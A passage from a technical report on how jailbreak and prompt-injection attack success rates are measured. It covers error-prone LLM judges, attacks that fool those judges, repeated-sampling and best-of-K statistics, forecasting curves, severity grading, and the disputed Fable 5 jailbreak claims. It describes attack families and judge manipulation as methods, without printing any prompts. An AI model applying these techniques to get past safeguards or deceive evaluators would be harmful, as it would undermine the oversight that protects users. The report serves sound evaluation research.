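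The results for the general models provide little evidence about the large models that many testers now use as judges, because the general models Gao tested were small. Gao also did not try to improve the models' instructions, which may explain some of the harmful responses they missed. The reversal rates for the two Qwen models are based on only 47 and 16 responses.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This correction can be far too small for a strong defence, because precision falls when real successes are rare. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. With the same error rate against a defence whose true success rate is 1%, the measured rate would be 16.8%, and multiplying by the classifier's original precision of 83.5% would lower it only to 14%.

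In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check with 6,642 human labels. They used five kinds of attack on four open models and collected labels only for responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labelers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. Neither adjusting the threshold nor combining the judges solved the problem, and the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

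The title overstates how poorly the judges perform in ordinary use. The sample contained only responses that had already triggered one judge, so it left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. One of the attacks also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave false positives many chances to appear. But an attack's success rate counts only flagged responses, and most of the flags in this sample were false.

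The human labels in that study also measured compliance rather than whether a response would help someone do harm. Labelers rated responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating of 3 or higher as harmful, even for malicious code that would not run. The share of flagged responses that could have helped someone do harm was therefore probably below 22%.

Newer judges also disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, compares two recent safety classifiers as judges and reports that the attack success rates they measured differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

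### Attacks on the judge

A judge can also be wrong because someone has deliberately misled it. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a testing program called RobustJudge to measure this. The revised version covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Its judges grade the quality of translations, summaries, code and reasoning, not harmfulness.

The researchers had a language model write deliberately poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and let each attack alter them. In one test, the judge scored a single answer, and the attack succeeded if the score rose by more than the answer's measured quality did. In the other, the judge compared the altered answer with a good reference answer, and the attack succeeded if the judge chose the altered one.

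The strongest attack on translation combined several simple tricks. It succeeded 94.6% of the time with single answers and 51.1% in the comparisons, where choosing at random would give 50%. The single-answer figure makes the attack look more effective than it was, because even a tiny rise in the score counts as a success. Across seven attacks, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8% as a judge, but the scores it gave rose by an average of only 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale after allowing for changes in quality.

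The judge's instructions greatly affected how often it failed. Against one attack, the small model Mistral-7B failed 37.5% of the time with one set of instructions and 96.3% with another. Optimized instructions reduced the failure rate to 14.2%. Models built for reasoning were not consistently harder to fool. Breaking the text into different tokens before the judge reads it blocked the most attacks of any defence, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring.

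These rates do not carry over directly to jailbreak tests. In RobustJudge the attacker writes the answer that the judge reads, while someone attacking a chatbot can influence the answer only through the request. Reward hacking is still possible when an automated attacker uses the judge's score to guide its search. Testers also have reason to publish the exact instructions they used, since the instructions affect the results.

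### Rechecking apparent successes

One remedy is to use a fast judge during the attack and stricter ones afterwards. Franco did this in AI4I's June 2026 study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The study used a program called HackAgent to run four families of attack: tree search, repeated rewriting, one-shot persuasion and fixed disguises. A fast scorer guided the attacks and flagged apparent successes, which a panel of other models then judged again.

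The first version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses, so the panel's decision effectively depended on a single vote. Franco later replaced the panel with five judges from five companies, counted a success only if at least four agreed, and added Fable 5.1. Tree search's success rate against Opus 4.8 was 8.5% with the new panel, compared with about 11% before.

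Just under half of the 6,840 flagged responses survived the second check, but the share varied greatly between attacks.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| Repeated rewriting | 15.5% | 29.6% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |

Without the panel, repeated rewriting would have looked more than six times as successful against Opus 4.8. The 93.8% for Fable 5.1 is not directly comparable with the other tree search figures because that test used a different fast scorer.

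The voting rule matters almost as much as the choice of judges. For tree search and persuasion combined, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one vote is enough, 5.8% if four are needed and 1.4% if all five judges must agree. The corresponding rates for Fable 5.1 are 9.9%, 8.2% and 4.1%. Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 when one vote is enough, but less vulnerable under the two stricter rules. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

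A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly confirms 20% of harmless responses. If their errors are independent, at least four will be wrong together on only 0.7% of those responses, but if they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Schwinn and colleagues' results suggest that safety judges do share some weaknesses. Four of Franco's five judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of responses, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was much stricter and confirmed only 20%. The four may have agreed because they were right or because they shared a mistake, and only human review could show which. Franco read small samples but did not have people check the confirmed successes on a large scale.

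The panel also reviewed only responses that the fast scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not find missed ones. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds, which is right only if the panel confirmed few false successes.

In the study, an attack's success rate also depended on how often the model answered at all. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of the attempts using tree search or persuasion, and Fable 5 in only 56%. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, but among the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Fable 5 did better against tree search mostly because it more often returned no text. An empty reply protects the public, but it may also frustrate users with harmless requests.

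### What counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5

In June 2026, two disputes about Fable 5 depended on how success was defined. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model by bypassing its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents and published screenshots as evidence. Pliny said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

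Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity such as developing biological weapons. In its view, Pliny had only got the model to continue after a refusal, and the separate classifiers were still working. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

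Pliny claimed that the model had complied, while Anthropic asked whether the answers gave dangerous help, so both could be right. Anthropic lists the model's safety training among its safeguards, so getting past a refusal defeats one layer of protection even if it leads to nothing dangerous. SecurityWeek describes no examination of the screenshots other than Anthropic's own.

The second dispute concerned the report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 on June 12. Anthropic says the report came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This time the classifiers had let through something they were meant to block. Anthropic still called the jailbreak minor, because the work was routine and defensive and fell within the classifiers' safety margin. It also tested eight other models,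 including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same demonstration.

Moussouris, the security expert, went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any jailbreak. The evidence supports calling the incident a classifier failure, but according to Anthropic, the failure gave an attacker nothing that weaker models could not provide.

### Grading severity instead of counting successes

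A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a catastrophic one. On June 26, the think tank CNAS (2026) urged the US government to set up a process for assessing new jailbreaks and matching its response to their severity.

After access to Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

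- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** measures how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

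Because capability gain is relative to existing tools, a jailbreak's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0. The Amazon researchers' technique would also score low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work.

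In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

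Severity grades cannot replace success rates because the two measure different things. Anthropic's scale grades a technique, while a success rate is calculated from responses, so a technique that works once in a thousand attempts may still be severe. Grading also depends partly on judgement, particularly about how much an attacker gains. Developers have an incentive to give low grades to jailbreaks of their own products, and Anthropic's rule against lowering the provisional level does not prevent low initial scores.

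## How successes are counted

Researchers turn a judge's verdicts into an attack success rate in several ways, and the choice of method can change the rate more than the choice of attack does. The same small set of verdicts can give a rate of 20% or 80%, depending on the method.

### Four rates from one set of results

In a hypothetical test, an attacker tries each of four jailbreaks, A to D, once on each of five target requests. A 1 means the judge counted the response as a success.

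| Target request | A | B | C | D | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Successes** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Let v(i, j) be the verdict on attempt j at request i, R the number of requests, and K the number of attempts at each request. The following four quantities are all called attack success rate.

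| Rate | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Σᵢ Σⱼ v(i, j) / (R × K) | 6/20 = 30% |
| Per target request, one attempt each (one-shot) | Σᵢ v(i, 1) / R | 1/5 = 20% |
| Per target request, K attempts each (best-of-K) | Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j) / R | 4/5 = 80% |
| One universal jailbreak for all requests | maxⱼ Σᵢ v(i, j) / R | 3/5 = 60% |

The last two formulas differ only in the order of their steps. The attacker can use a different jailbreak for each request under the best-of-K rate, but must use the same one for every request under the universal rate. A developer worried about a persistent attacker with one goal needs the best-of-K rate. The universal rate matters more if the concern is that one person will find a jailbreak and thousands of others will copy it.

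Researchers do not use these names consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known jailbreak study uses "Top-1" for what this report calls the best-of-K rate, while another uses it for the universal rate, so "Top-1" could mean 80% or 60% in the example. They also distinguish between a universal rate measured on the requests used to pick the best jailbreak and one measured on new requests. Jailbreak B's 60% is the first kind, which favours B because it was picked for doing best on those same five requests. To learn how well B works in general, the tester would have to try it on new ones.

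The per-attempt rate depends on when the attacker stops. If the attacker in the example tried A to D in order and moved on after each success, it would make 12 attempts and succeed 4 times, for a rate of 33% instead of 30%. The rate also depends on who is attacking. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public prompt injection competition with more than 272,000 attempts and published the share of attempts against each model that succeeded. This rate combines the results of skilled attackers and beginners, and it can be low even when attackers have broken every model, as they did in this competition.

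A tester who has stored all the verdicts can calculate the best-of-K rate for any smaller K as well. If c of the n stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that K attempts drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. In the example, any two attempts at request 1 include a success, half of the pairs do for requests 2, 3 and 4, and none do for request 5. The best-of-2 rate is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5, or 50%.

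### How retries raise the rate

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

best-of-K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th, and is 98% after 392.

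In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings with which the model generates its answer. They compared it with the gradient method GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and succeeded if the judge accepted the most harmful-looking one. GCG got only one answer per request.

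An attack that works once in a hundred tries will almost always succeed at least once in 392, so Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate does not show that it is better than GCG, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, drawn from the 500 versions of its added text that it produced during its search. Counting only final answers also leaves out the computing time GCG used for those 500 search steps.

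An "attempt" can mean either a new version of the prompt or another answer to the same version, so a report that gives only K doesn't show which kind it counts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study of an attack that makes random changes to a prompt until one version works, found little benefit in drawing several answers per version. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied the two kinds of attempt separately on small open models. A second answer to the same version helped about as much as a new version, but further answers helped less.

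### Why the average success probability is not enough

The formula holds for one request. For a set of requests, the best-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K over the requests, which is not the same as putting the average p into the formula. The three sets of requests below all have an average p of 1%.

| Requests | One-shot | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
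| All have p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| A tenth have p = 10%, the rest zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred has p = 50.5%, the rest 0.5% | 1% | 5.8% | 40% | 99% |

A tester who made one attempt per request could not tell these three sets apart. In the second set, retries soon break the vulnerable tenth of requests, and further retries break no more. The third set looks safest at 10 attempts but is almost completely broken at 1,000. For a given average, variation between requests always lowers the best-of-K rate, because further attempts are wasted on requests that have already been broken. The simple formula with the average p is therefore an upper limit, provided the attempts are independent.

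Real results can fall far below that limit. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which Gray Swan attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance in every case, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate is close to the formula's at ten attempts and falls far below it only later, when the easy cases are gone.

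The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, departed from the formula much sooner. VentureBeat took its figures from the February 2026 system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have passed 78% by the eighth. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some cases must have been much harder than average, or later attempts largely repeated earlier ones. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

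### What repeated sampling achieves on its own

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from having many tries. They used two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model and the same 100 harmful requests as the original study. For each request, they drew 49 answers under each of the 49 settings to compare one answer with the best of 49 under the same setting.

The most important setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. On the larger model, the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature, while the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The original study had concluded that certain settings make models more vulnerable. Measured by the one-shot rate, this was mostly untrue for the larger model, though the smaller model's rate rose more clearly.

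The best-of-49 rate rose because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. In an extreme case, a model at low temperature might always answer 20 of the 100 requests and never answer the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates would both be 20%. If a high temperature gave every request a 20% chance instead, the one-shot rate would still be 20%, but the best-of-49 rate would be almost 100%. The actual change was smaller but in the same direction. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to make at least one success likely in 49 tries.

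The experiment also varied how the best answer was chosen. Huang and colleagues had used a scorer model to choose the most harmful-looking answer and a judge model to grade it. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with using the judge for both steps, so that an attack succeeded if the judge accepted any of the 49 answers. The success rate was only modestly lower with the separate scorer. This does not show that the successes were real, however, because Huang and colleagues had trained the scorer and the judge in the same way on similar data. If one model wrongly rated an answer as harmful, the other probably would have too.

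In a second experiment, the researchers took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and gave them to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers per request at a high temperature and counted a success if the judge accepted at least one, which gave a success rate of 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests with one answer each, and 88% for their best jailbreak with about 50 tries. Most of their other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

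The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless, so every rate in the comparison overstates the danger. Even so, asking the same question 50 times did about as well as the best of the 17 methods and better than most of them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that the jailbreak beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

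### How retries multiply the judge's errors

Each retry also gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success. If a defence never fails but the judge wrongly marks a share f of responses as successful attacks, the reported best-of-K rate is 1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Judge's false positive rate | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
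| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

A judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes would be acceptable for many one-shot tests, but with 100 attempts per request it makes a perfect defence appear to fail on 63% of requests. To keep that reported rate at 1%, the judge could wrongly flag only one response in 10,000.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely for all requests. If the mistakes cluster on a few topics, the reported rate will be lower, for the same reason that variation in p lowers the true rate. For example, if the judge makes mistakes on only a tenth of the requests, the best-of-K rate reported for a perfect defence can't exceed 10%.

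Biroli's study made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. One automated judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the responses as unsafe, while HarmBench's trained classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check of 500 responses from one of the target models, a human reviewer agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. If about 86% of all Granite's flags were wrong, its false alarms came to nearly 4% of all responses. If every response were equally likely to trigger a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce a best-of-100 rate of about 98%.

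The choice of judge therefore determined whether any requests appeared to withstand every attempt. With Granite as the judge, even the hardest of the 400 requests succeeded about once in 100 attempts on the smaller of the two main target models. Under stricter labels, which relied on HarmBench's classifier or required both judges to agree, up to 43 requests never succeeded.

Reviewers can correct a best-of-K rate with less work than a per-attempt rate, because they can stop checking a request's flagged responses once they find one real success. Requests with only false alarms take longer, since reviewers have to reject every flag before counting the request as unbroken.

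### Success as a curve

A best-of-K rate gives the success rate for one number of attempts, K, chosen by the tester. A fuller report plots the success rate against K, so that readers can find the rate for the number of attempts they consider realistic. If a service closes an account after 20 blocked requests, for example, the rate at 20 attempts matters more for a single account than the rate at 1,000. The horizontal axis can also show queries, computing time or money, which would account for the resources used by a search like GCG's.

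Curves that plot success rate against number of attempts can cross, so the rate at one attempt may not show which attack is the greater threat over many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt per request, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM did better than an attack that changes letters and capitals at random. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

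The ranking of defences can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In the mathematical model that Biroli fitted to his results, a defence whose strength varies widely between requests is weaker than a more uniform one against a few attempts but stronger against very many. Attackers get through on its poorly protected requests early, while a few very well-protected requests resist for a long time.

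Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Gray Swan ran the test using 1,804 attacks from its competitions, across 37 scenarios. The models had their standard classifiers but no special protection against prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
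|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

The three figures for Fable 5.1 are based on only 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, according to the system card. With so few successes, the rates at 10 and 15 attempts are close to 10 and 15 times that rate and add little information. One success more or fewer would change all three figures by about a fifth. Success also varied widely by setting. At 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was operating a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Fifteen attempts is few for an automated attacker, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that most of the departure from equal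 odds may come after that point.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

Measuring a curve out to thousands of attempts is expensive, so researchers try to predict its far end from its beginning. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted its results with

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants that depend on the attack and the target. The study used this curve to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. When the success rate is high, the left side is approximately the share of requests still unbroken. The formula then means that every tenfold increase in attempts reduces this share by the same factor. With b = 0.4, for example, it falls to about 40% of its previous value.

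This is a power law, which is much slower than the decay for a single request, whose chance of remaining unbroken is (1 − p)^K. The difference arises because p varies across requests. After K attempts, most of the unbroken requests have p below roughly 1/K, so how fast the curve keeps rising depends on how many requests are that hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves, for repeated attempts in general, that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the distribution of single-attempt success rates behaves like a power law near zero, with exponent b − 1.

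Feng and colleagues used this connection to make forecasts. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes for each request. If n is the number of attempts already made, the forecast for a larger number N is

best-of-N ≈ 1 − (1 − best-of-n) × (n/N)^α.

The parameter α describes how many requests have success rates near zero, and a low α means that there are many. Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%, and with α = 0.2 it is 75%. (The paper's own explanation reverses this and links a low α to fast growth, which contradicts its formula.)

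One method forecasts an attack's success rate over many attempts from a smaller number of attempts. In tests on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges, it used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the best-of-K formula is simpler, but gave an error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. In one case, the simpler approach predicted a success rate of 65% and the new method predicted 89%, while the true rate was 88%.

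The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three examples, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts are easier because they use data from 200 attempts per request. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests. The method also does not correct for the judge's errors, so a forecast made with a lenient judge includes responses that the judge would wrongly count as successes.

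A Beta distribution doesn't always fit the success rates across requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to an attack that combined several techniques. The attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests, rarely for others, and not once in 100 attempts for a large share. No single Beta distribution could represent this pattern, so the researchers added a separate group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. That group caps the forecast however many attempts are made, and 100 attempts are too few to show that a success rate is zero. An attack with a 0.1% success rate on a request has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

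Biroli disputes the power law. In his data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, instead of staying constant. His alternative has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the curve gradually steepens. He fitted it to results for up to 100 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. On two small open models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution.

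Other researchers had reported that the attack success rate suddenly climbs faster at very large budgets. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once the attacker has succeeded on nearly every request, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one, and the chance that it remains unbroken shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. When he repeated the analysis with random subsets of his 400 requests, larger subsets showed the speed-up at larger budgets. A sudden rise at the end of a published curve may therefore reflect a small number of test requests rather than a weakness in the model.

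Both forecasting methods assume that the attacker makes each attempt in the same way and learns nothing from the last one. Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step, such as GCG and PAIR. For an adaptive attacker, p can change during the attack. For example, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker broke one defence only late in its training, so a forecast from its early attempts would have been far too low.

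## When two success rates can be compared, and what a rate of zero shows

A success rate describes only the attempts a tester made, but people quote it to support wider claims, such as that one classifier is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published success rates often cannot support these claims.

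### What a success rate estimates

In a hypothetical medical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or the standard one. Three years later, 65% of patients given the new treatment and 40% of those given the standard one are alive. These figures are facts about the patients in the trial. To claim that the new treatment helps patients in general, the researchers must use the figures as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. Calling the new treatment superior also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects or cost might matter too.

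Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured number accurately reflects its underlying quantity. A trial would fail this condition if its staff traced deaths more thoroughly in one group than in the other.

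In red teaming, the underlying quantity is a probability, and a probabilistic threat model defines it. The model has three parts: success criteria s, which state exactly which responses count as harmful; a distribution D of target requests, which states how likely the attacker is to want each one answered; and conditions C, such as the attacker's access and budget. For an attack with one attempt per request, the probability is

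α = P(s(response to x) = 1), where x is drawn from D and attacked under C.

The tester estimates α by measuring a success rate, with a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of the distribution. Two rates are comparable if their αs are worth comparing and each rate is a good estimate of its own α.

Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee comparable results. If a developer has trained its new model on the test requests, the test no longer measures the same thing. Different procedures can give comparable results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a test for toxic speech in Canada that needs one definition of toxic speech but separate tools for English and French.

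### Comparisons that fail

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten target requests for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. Jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chu and colleagues presented as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something, not for the model to do it.

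Comparing categories would be risky even if every request were harmful, because the requests in one category may be harder to get answered. The comparison would make sense if each list were a sample of what real users ask, but it would then show which kind of harmful answer users receive more often, not which kind of harm the model resists better under attack.

The conditions of an attack can also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that gave one attack 392 answers per request and the other only one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that such differences can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 responses. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% with one response. When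 both were allowed at most five responses, DeepInception's success rate was 50 percentage points higher. For this second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* points out that the best results two papers report for their own attacks may not be comparable if one attack depends more on its settings than the other. Papers also rarely report which requests each version of an attack succeeded on, so readers cannot work out how many requests at least one version succeeded on.

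Third, a comparison can fail because the judge makes different errors on different systems or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used two judges on the same jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

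Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger disagreement when they tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It ranked first of the eight, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers read, the target had only translated the request back into English.

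The stricter judge was not stricter on every attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, put the success rate at 62.7% for the translation attack and 0% for DeepInception, while the language model put DeepInception's at 37.3%. The study has no human labels for the individual responses, so it cannot show which judge was right about DeepInception.

Rankings are more stable when the same judge scores all the attacks under the same rules. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a study from Qualcomm, asked a judge for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. The test set had only ten requests, and both judges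 were versions of Llama Guard, which may share blind spots. The result gives some support to rankings within one study, but none to comparing success rates between a paper that asked for one verdict and a paper that asked for ten.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers write down the threat model first and choose quantities whose comparison would support the intended claim. Testers should then check that answering each target request would meet the success criteria. They should also measure the judge's errors separately for each system and attack, and correct the success rates if the errors differ. Few of these problems can be fixed afterwards without detailed records, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper.

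### How far chance can move a rate

Two comparable rates can still differ by luck. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 100 target requests and attack B on 42. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p̂ measured on n requests is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n),

which gives 21% to 39% for A and 32% to 52% for B. To compare the attacks, the tester needs an interval for the difference. If each attack faced its own 100 requests, this is

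12% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100),

or −1 to 25 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so B's lead could be chance.

A tester who gives both attacks the same 100 requests can often learn more, because some requests are easy for any attack and others are hard. Suppose both attacks succeed on 26 requests, only A succeeds on 4 and only B on 16. The interval calculated from the difference on each request (1, 0 or −1) is about 4 to 20 points, which excludes zero. This helps only if the two attacks tend to succeed on the same requests. It also requires the results for each request, so it can't be done from a paper that publishes only the two totals.

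The usual formula is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. When an attack never succeeds, p̂ = 0 and the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 3.7% when none of 100 requests succeeds.

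### What no successes in n attempts can show

A simple rule gives nearly the same answer. The highest success rate per attempt, p, that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which n independent attempts have a 5% chance of all failing:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

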